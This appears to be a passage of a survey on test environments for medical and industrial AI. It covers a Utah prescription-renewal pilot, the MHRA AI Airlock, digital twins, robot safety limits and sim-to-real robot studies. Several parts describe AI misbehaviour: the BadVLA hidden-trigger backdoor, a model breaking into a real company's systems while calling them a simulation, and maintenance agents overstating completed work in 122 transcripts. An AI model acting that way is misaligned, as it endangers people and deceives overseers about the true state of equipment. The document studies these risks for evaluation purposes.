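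In the trial's clinics, ignoring the tool's good advice seems to have been a bigger problem than deferring to its bad advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of its red alerts and judged 91.8% of the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases, and the experts thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 71.6%. The experts found only 42 cases of unsafe or inappropriate advice, which is a small sample for measuring how often clinicians defer to the tool when it is wrong.

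### Prescription renewals in Utah

AI Consult advises clinicians but can't prescribe, and its mistakes affect a patient only if a clinician acts on them. The Penda studies therefore provide little evidence about agents that act alone. Unsafe or inappropriate advice in 4.2% of red alerts may be tolerable when a clinician can reject it, but an agent that carried out the same advice would make a mistake in about one in 24 of these cases. Red alerts concern suspected serious problems, so the rate for routine work could be much lower.

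In December 2025, Utah and the company Doctronic began a pilot in which an AI system autonomously handles routine prescription renewals for people with chronic conditions. Mondaq's *Testing The Boundaries Of Artificial Intelligence In Care Delivery* describes the pilot's legal basis, an agreement under the state's regulatory sandbox that temporarily relaxes the laws that allow only licensed people to prescribe. The system can renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if a clinician has prescribed it before.

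The patient confirms that they are in Utah, chooses one of their earlier prescriptions and answers clinical questions. If the system finds a renewal appropriate, it sends the prescription directly to a pharmacy. It refers uncertain cases to a physician. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that the pilot covers 190 common drugs and excludes painkillers, ADHD drugs and injections. Physicians review the first 250 renewals in each drug class. After that, the system works alone in that class, subject to sampling and audits.

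Even if the physicians found no mistakes in 250 renewals, the 95% upper limit on the error rate would be about 3/250, or 1.2%. That limit applies to the whole class of drugs. If a class contained five equally common drugs, each would have 50 reviews and a limit of about 6%. The reviewing physician may also miss the same problems as the system. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, told Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that patients sometimes mention a headache or rash at a renewal, and a clinician then considers whether the drug is to blame. If the system never asks about such symptoms, a physician who reads its record won't learn of them.

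Doctronic told regulators that its system had matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases, which the company reviewed itself. The cases were not prescription renewals, and matching a physician's plan does not show that the patient had a good outcome. A more useful figure would be how often physicians overturned one of the first 250 renewals in each class. ConsumerAffairs' *Utah makes history* reports that data from the pilot will be made public, including safety outcomes and how long refills take.

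The company has malpractice insurance that holds the system to the same standard as a physician. An injured patient therefore has someone to claim from, but must first connect the injury with the renewal. A drug that slowly damages the kidneys may cause no symptoms for months, and a 90-day renewal delays the next chance to notice the damage.

Supporters argue that missed medication also harms people, and that a $4 renewal could help those who struggle to see a doctor. On that view, the pilot should be compared with the care these patients would otherwise get, which may be none. Physicians' groups object to removing the doctor altogether. The head of the American Medical Association warned of serious risks without physician input, and Constantin (2026), in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*, reports that the state's own medical board wants the pilot halted. Associated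 Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. The pilot was apparently still running on 12 October, when Yesil (2026), in *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills*, described the renewals in the present tense.

Both sides would learn more from a comparison than from a count of complaints. Utah could randomly assign some eligible patients to a physician and follow both groups, as the Kenyan trial did. Serious harm from a routine renewal is probably rare, so the trial might need a very large number of patients.

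### AI Airlock and TEF-Health

The UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, runs a more cautious kind of sandbox called the AI Airlock, where developers and the regulator work together to find where existing rules fit AI badly. The NHS's *Building on the spirit of exploration* describes two test environments. The virtual one uses synthetic data or past records with identities removed. The real-world one uses similar data in a clinical setting, under supervision and without affecting anyone's care.

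MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) covers seven products, chosen from 51 applications. Four went through "simulation only", meaning workshops where experts discussed scenarios. The companies ran and analysed the virtual and real-world tests themselves, according to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report*, so the findings are not independent evaluations.

TORTUS, which listens to consultations and drafts the notes, offers the clearest comparison between simulated and live results. Its developer tested two safeguards offline and then in a shadow run on real consultations. The first removes invented content, and it worked in both settings. The second stops users from manipulating the system into going beyond its purpose. It did well against simulated attacks but made no significant difference in the clinic, because the clinicians weren't trying to manipulate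 the system. It could still be useful elsewhere, since some of Utah's patients might have a motive to mislead a system that controls their prescriptions.

Without active safeguards, about 39% of TORTUS's real notes showed signs of content outside its intended purpose, which is to record a consultation and not to influence the diagnosis. With safeguards, 20% did. Such content appeared without any attack, so a test using only hostile prompts would have missed the more common problem.

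Products that analyse images are difficult to test for a different reason. Tissue slides vary in stain, scanner and resolution, and each can change what the software detects. The correct answer may also be in doubt. Octopath, which examines slides for cancer, reportedly found 32% more dividing cells than pathologists, and molecular staining supported many of the extra detections. If testers had treated the pathologists' counts as correct, they would have scored those detections as errors.

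In the EU, companies can test medical AI and robots through TEF-Health, a partly EU-funded network of hospitals, laboratories and research institutes. It provides facilities and expertise, whereas AI Airlock provides access to a regulator. Neither replaces product approval, and a developer who wants to try a device on patients in the EU must still follow the rules on real-world testing.

### Monitoring after approval

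Regulators approve a product as it was when they assessed it, but the software, patients and users all change. In a workshop, Octopath's developer presented a model that detected about 91% of its targets, but the rate varied noticeably from week to week as the mix of patients shifted. An average can also hide poor performance in one group of patients. If a tool detects 92% of skin cancers in a group with 95% of the cases, and 60% in the group with the rest, its overall rate is still 90.4%. DeepX, a company with a skin cancer tool, used its place in AI Airlock to study how to monitor results across skin tones. Monitoring is even harder for rare diseases, because a hospital may see too few patients to notice a decline in performance.

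A developer may also want to update the product without a new assessment each time. A predetermined change control plan lists the permitted changes in advance, with the tests each one must pass and how to reverse it. NHS England's Safe Summarisation, a tool that drafts discharge summaries, shows how this could work. Its monitoring tracks invented content and missing information, and a planned change must pass checks on the same measures before it goes ahead. Draft UK regulations now provide for such plans, but only for products that an outside body has to assess.

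Users' attention needs monitoring as well. TORTUS had a precision of 0.989 in live use, or about 90 correct items for every wrong one. Workshop participants expected clinicians to check less carefully as they got used to such accuracy. The MHRA therefore treats human review as a safeguard that can weaken over time, and suggests that falling review times or fewer edits may be warning signs. Either could also mean that the notes have improved. The third phase of the programme, announced on 6 October 2026 according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock*, focuses on oversight after approval.

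Testers could measure clinicians' attention more directly by planting mistakes, as they could with staff who approve refunds. But in a clinic, a planted mistake that nobody catches could end up in a real patient's record. Testers would need to use fictitious patients, whom clinicians might recognise as fake, or have software remove the mistake before anyone could act on it.

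## Test environments for manufacturing and industrial robots

A factory machine may carry out a command within milliseconds, whereas a doctor can reject an AI system's advice before it affects a patient. A robot arm strong enough to lift a car door can also crush a person. Many production lines run on programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small industrial computers that can stay in service for decades and were not designed for instructions from an AI agent. Testing on the line is also expensive because one stopped machine can idle every machine after it.

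A correct command can also fail because it arrives late. Singh and colleagues distinguish hard real-time systems, which must meet every deadline, from firm ones, which discard late results, and soft ones, which tolerate some delay. Average response time is a poor test of whether a hard real-time system meets its deadlines. If a controller receives a command every 10 milliseconds and one in 10,000 is late, the average barely changes, but 36 commands arrive late every hour.

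### One change to a production cell

Suppose a robot arm picks metal parts off a conveyor and places them in a press. A part arrives every six seconds. An AI agent studies the cell's records and proposes running the conveyor and the arm 20% faster, so that a part arrives every five seconds and output rises from 600 to 720 parts an hour.

Engineers first try the change in a digital twin, where they can replay last month's production at the new speed. The twin may show that the arm would hit a guard rail, or that the press can't keep up. The results depend on the values in the model. If the real gripper has worn and now takes 0.2 seconds longer to close, a twin that still uses the old closing time will wrongly show that the arm has enough time.

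Next, they connect the real PLC to a computer that simulates the conveyor, arm and press. This hardware-in-the-loop test can reveal that the PLC's old software rejects the new setting, or that it responds too slowly when the network is busy. At a conveyor speed of 0.6 metres per second, a part travels 3 centimetres during a 50-millisecond delay, which could be enough for the gripper to miss it. Engineers can also simulate a broken sensor. The simulator has to keep time as strictly as the PLC does, because a pause for calculation would distort the measured response.

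The third step uses the real arm and real parts in a guarded cell with nobody inside. Engineers run the arm slowly at first and measure grip, vibration and force. They may find that oily parts slip at the higher speed, which a simulation with the wrong friction would not show. A software mistake can now break the gripper, so Singh and colleagues call for a tested way to stop the machine before commands reach powered equipment.

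On the running line, a technician approves the change for one shift and keeps the old settings ready. Only this step includes the full variety of parts, the heat that builds up over hours and the workers who clear jams. It also shows whether the change is worthwhile. At the new rate, a ten-minute stoppage loses 120 parts, as many as the higher speed adds in an hour.

### Safety limits the agent cannot change

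Limits on force, speed and access belong in separate safety hardware, such as a gate switch that cuts power to the robot arm or a relay that trips when the arm moves too fast. An agent should have no password or network route that lets it alter these limits. Keeping them separate protects people from the agent's mistakes and from ordinary software faults. Singh and colleagues give the example of a software stop command that waits in the same blocked queue as the commands it is meant to cancel.

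The production cell shows why the agent shouldn't adjust such limits even with good intentions. Suppose a light curtain, a row of beams that detects a person entering, stands 70 centimetres from the arm. It takes 0.1 seconds to react and the arm takes 0.3 seconds to stop. Someone walking at 1.6 metres per second covers

1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 metres

in that time, so the arm stops before the person reaches it. At 20% higher speed with the same braking, the arm needs 0.36 seconds to stop. The person then covers about 74 centimetres and reaches an arm that is still moving. The arm's energy also rises with the square of its speed, so it is 44% higher. A fixed speed limit in the safety hardware would block the agent's change until a qualified person had moved the curtain or improved the braking.

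Testers have to check the hardware as well. They can send old or delayed commands, measure how quickly the relay responds and confirm that the machine doesn't restart by itself after a stop. A safety system that shares a sensor with the agent's controller isn't fully independent, because one false reading could affect both.

### A twin connected to the plant

A digital twin's connection to the plant can cause harm in either direction.

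If an attacker or a faulty sensor feeds the twin false data, such as a cool temperature for a press that is overheating, a speed that damages the press may pass the test. The test record would be complete and unaltered, but it would misstate the press's condition. The same can happen when someone replaces a sensor or changes how often it reports, and nobody updates the twin.

Some companies also let a digital twin send settings back to the plant to save time. An agent that tries a thousand settings in what it has been told is a simulation could then change a real machine. Agents may not notice that the systems they are working on are real. Claude Mythos 5 described a real company's systems as a simulation while it was breaking into them.

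A link that physically carries data only from the plant to the twin stops the twin from affecting the plant through that link, but false data can still reach the twin. To guard against false data, engineers need to authenticate each source and regularly compare the twin's predictions with separate measurements. When a tested setting is ready for the plant, a person can transfer it through a different route that checks it against fixed limits.

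### A water plant and a robot beside people

Singh and colleagues apply their weakest-evidence rule to two industrial examples, both with hypothetical test campaigns. Under this rule, a claim can be no stronger than the evidence for its least supported requirement.

The first example uses SWaT, a water-treatment testbed with real controllers and instruments. A detector recognises attacks on SWaT, and its developers claim that it will protect another water plant. The testbed provides strong evidence in several respects, because it records the process fully, keeps the attacks contained and has a realistic network. But the other plant may have a different layout, and its attackers may have different access. The claim is weak because it relies on weak evidence that the attacks are representative and that detection will carry over. The developers can still claim that the detector worked on SWaT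 against the attacks tested. A sensible next step would be to test it on WADI, a second water testbed with a different process.

In the second example, a vision-language-action (VLA) model controls a robot. The model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. The robot does well in many simulated runs, and its developers claim it can safely share a workspace with people.

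| Evidence the claim needs | Grade |
|---|---|
| Records of each run, control over conditions, enough runs | Strong |
| Agreement between simulated and real results on ordinary tasks | Moderate |
| Contact force | Weak |
| Time from camera image to movement under load | Weak |
| Behaviour under attacks and faults | Weak |

The last row includes hidden triggers. BadVLA, an attack demonstrated in simulation, makes a model misbehave only when a particular object is in view, so ordinary tests would not reveal the attack. Hardware that limits the robot's force could instead support the claim that the robot can't press hard enough to injure anyone, whatever the model does. That claim would depend much more on tests of the hardware than on the model.

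### How well simulation predicts real robots

Several recent studies ran vision-language-action (VLA) policies, which are trained robot controllers, on the same tasks in simulation and on real robots to see whether the scores match, or at least rank the policies in the same order. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turned short videos of real scenes into simulated scenes. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three existing simulators. *R2S-Eval* (Wang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) built a simulator to match one humanoid robot.

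| Study | Policies and tasks | Real trials | Agreement | Largest disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 4 policies, 6 scenes | 20 per policy and scene | Average correlation of 0.9 | Correlation of 0.81 in one scene |
| *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* | 5 policies, 9 tasks | 1,115 in total | Average rank correlation of 0.40 to 0.70, depending on the simulator | The best real policy came fourth |
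| Wang and colleagues | 6 policies, 7 tasks | 20 per policy and task | Average difference of 2.1 percentage points, same overall ranking | 7 points on one task |

The second study has the clearest changes in ranking. When the researchers altered lighting and image quality, the policy GR00T N1.7 came first on the real robot but fourth in the simulator VLA-Arena. Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

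where *d* is the difference between a policy's two ranks and *n* is the number of policies. The squared differences for the five policies add up to 20, so ρ = 1 − 120/120 = 0. When the researchers reworded the instructions instead, the same simulator put all five policies in the right order. A simulator can therefore be a good guide to one kind of change and useless for another. Each policy had only five real attempts per task under each condition, so chance may explain some of the disagreements.

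The simulator SIMPLER had the lowest average rank correlation, 0.40. Singh and colleagues based their "moderate" grade on a SIMPLER-style comparison, and that grade now seems too high for recent policies.

The correlations in *PolaRiS* are higher but are based on only four policies. The worst scene's correlation of 0.81 is weak evidence by itself, because four pairs of unrelated scores would have a correlation that high or higher nearly 10% of the time. An easy benchmark can also hide differences between policies. In the same study, nearly all the policies scored 90–95% on LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks, while their real-world results ranged from poor to good.

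Wang and colleagues report the closest match between simulated and real success rates, closer than chance would normally allow. A success rate of 60% measured in 20 independent trials has a standard error of about 11 points. Even with a perfect simulator, the simulated scores of the three stronger policies should have differed from the real ones by nearly nine points on average, but they differed by about 2.5. Similar starting positions in the two settings might explain part of this. The other three policies rarely succeeded in either setting, so their scores could easily agree. The lead researchers work at Sharpa, which makes the robot, so a repeat by an outside laboratory would be especially useful.

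If a factory adapts a policy for simulated testing but installs the original, it has tested a slightly different system from the one it will use. Wang and colleagues trained separate versions of each policy for simulation and reality. In the other two studies, a little extra training on simulated data improved agreement, though *PolaRiS* found that too much reduced it.

Some newer simulators are AI models that generate the next camera image after each movement. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.989 with RoboArena, a leaderboard of real robot tests, across eight policies. Jain and colleagues had less success with an earlier model of this type, which ranked policies wrongly and generated false events when the robot touched objects. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found strong correlations for four policies, but the simulated scores were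 slightly too high. This overestimate does little harm when choosing between policies, but it matters to a factory that has to plan for failures.

A production line needs more than a correct ranking of policies. The best policy in *R2S-Eval* succeeded in about 66% of real trials, on tabletop tasks such as stacking blocks. Success counts also don't distinguish a smooth placement from one that follows a failed grasp. If a part arrives every five seconds, a failed grasp could stop the line even when the robot then places the part correctly.

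### Agents that plan maintenance

Language-model agents are more likely to start with a factory's records than with its machinery. IBM's *AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on working with such records, using 141 scenarios about chillers and air-handling units, which cool buildings such as data centres. It gives agents 2.3 million sensor readings and about 4,200 maintenance orders from 11 years.

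In one scenario, a user asks for a forecast of a chiller's energy use. The agent has to find the right sensor and notice that it reads zero throughout the preceding days because the chiller was off. The agent fails if it produces a plausible number instead of saying that there isn't enough data for a forecast.

GPT-4.1 did best, completing 65% of the scenarios when it could choose each step after seeing the last result, and 38% when it had to plan all the steps in advance. Maintenance often depends on what an inspection finds, so a fixed plan is a poor fit. Two smaller models handled sensor and fault questions well but completed only 2 and 7 of 36 tasks involving maintenance orders. The 881 transcripts also contained 122 cases of agents overstating what they had completed. In a plant, that could leave a fault unrepaired while the records show it as fixed.

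The language model Llama 4 Maverick judged the results, and its verdicts agreed substantially with those of four experts on a sample of 40 tasks. But Maverick was also one of the models tested. Its score rose from 59% to 66%, a gain of about ten scenarios, after the researchers let agents ask for clarification. That gain would be more convincing with a different judge.

These scores are now old. According to *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (2026), the benchmark has grown to 467 scenarios, but GPT-4.1 still led its published leaderboard with about 65%. The scenarios use recorded data, so a bad recommendation has no effect on a real machine. A high score would support using an agent to prepare maintenance orders for an engineer, but not to change a controller's settings.

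### AI-MATTERS and factory trials

A small manufacturer may have neither a spare robot cell nor the staff to run these tests. AI-MATTERS is a European network of test facilities for such companies. Its budget is about €60 million, half of it from the EU, according to CIIRC CTU's *AI MAnufacturing Testing and experimenTation network For EuRopean industrieS*. Fraunhofer IPA's *AI-MATTERS as an innovation driver for AI in the European manufacturing sector* lists eight locations for the network, funding until the end of 2027, and subjects including human-robot collaboration, mobile robots, computer vision and quality control.

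DTI's *AI-MATTERS* describes two services in Denmark. One tests a new technology in a generic manufacturing setting and ends with a certification or suitability report. The other starts from a customer's needs and ends with a report comparing possible solutions. Barbieri (2025), in *TEF*, says start-ups and small firms get free access, with trials on production lines or in representative scenarios. A generic test could rule out an unsuitable gripper, but it wouldn't show how a suitable one works with a particular production cell's PLC and oily parts. The cell's owner would still need to test it in the guarded cell.

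All these descriptions come from the network's partners. Companies that sell robots have an even stronger interest in good results. Euronews (2026) reports that Alpha, a robot from the company Humanoid, picked and placed 83 units an hour in a trial at Ford in Cologne, against a target of 50, with 97% reliability in tasks described as fully autonomous. Humanoid says an hour of data collection on site was enough to prepare the model.

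The trial was a joint project of Humanoid and Ford, so these aren't independent findings. If 97% is the share of successful picks, the robot failed about 2.5 times an hour, or 20 times in an eight-hour shift. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often the robot recovered by itself, because one that drops a part and waits for help needs a worker nearby all day. An independent evaluator would record every intervention, how long it took and whether people could enter the robot's area while the robot was moving.

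Publicly funded trials can also examine how the technology affects workers. CORDIS, the EU's research information service, describes three pilots by the STAR project that assessed AI's technical and social performance, including whether it was trustworthy. One pilot, in a Philips factory in the Netherlands, used active learning for quality inspection. In active learning, the software typically selects the images with the least certain classifications for a person to label. The inspectors' labeling is part of the system, so a fair measure of its productivity has to include the time they spend on it.
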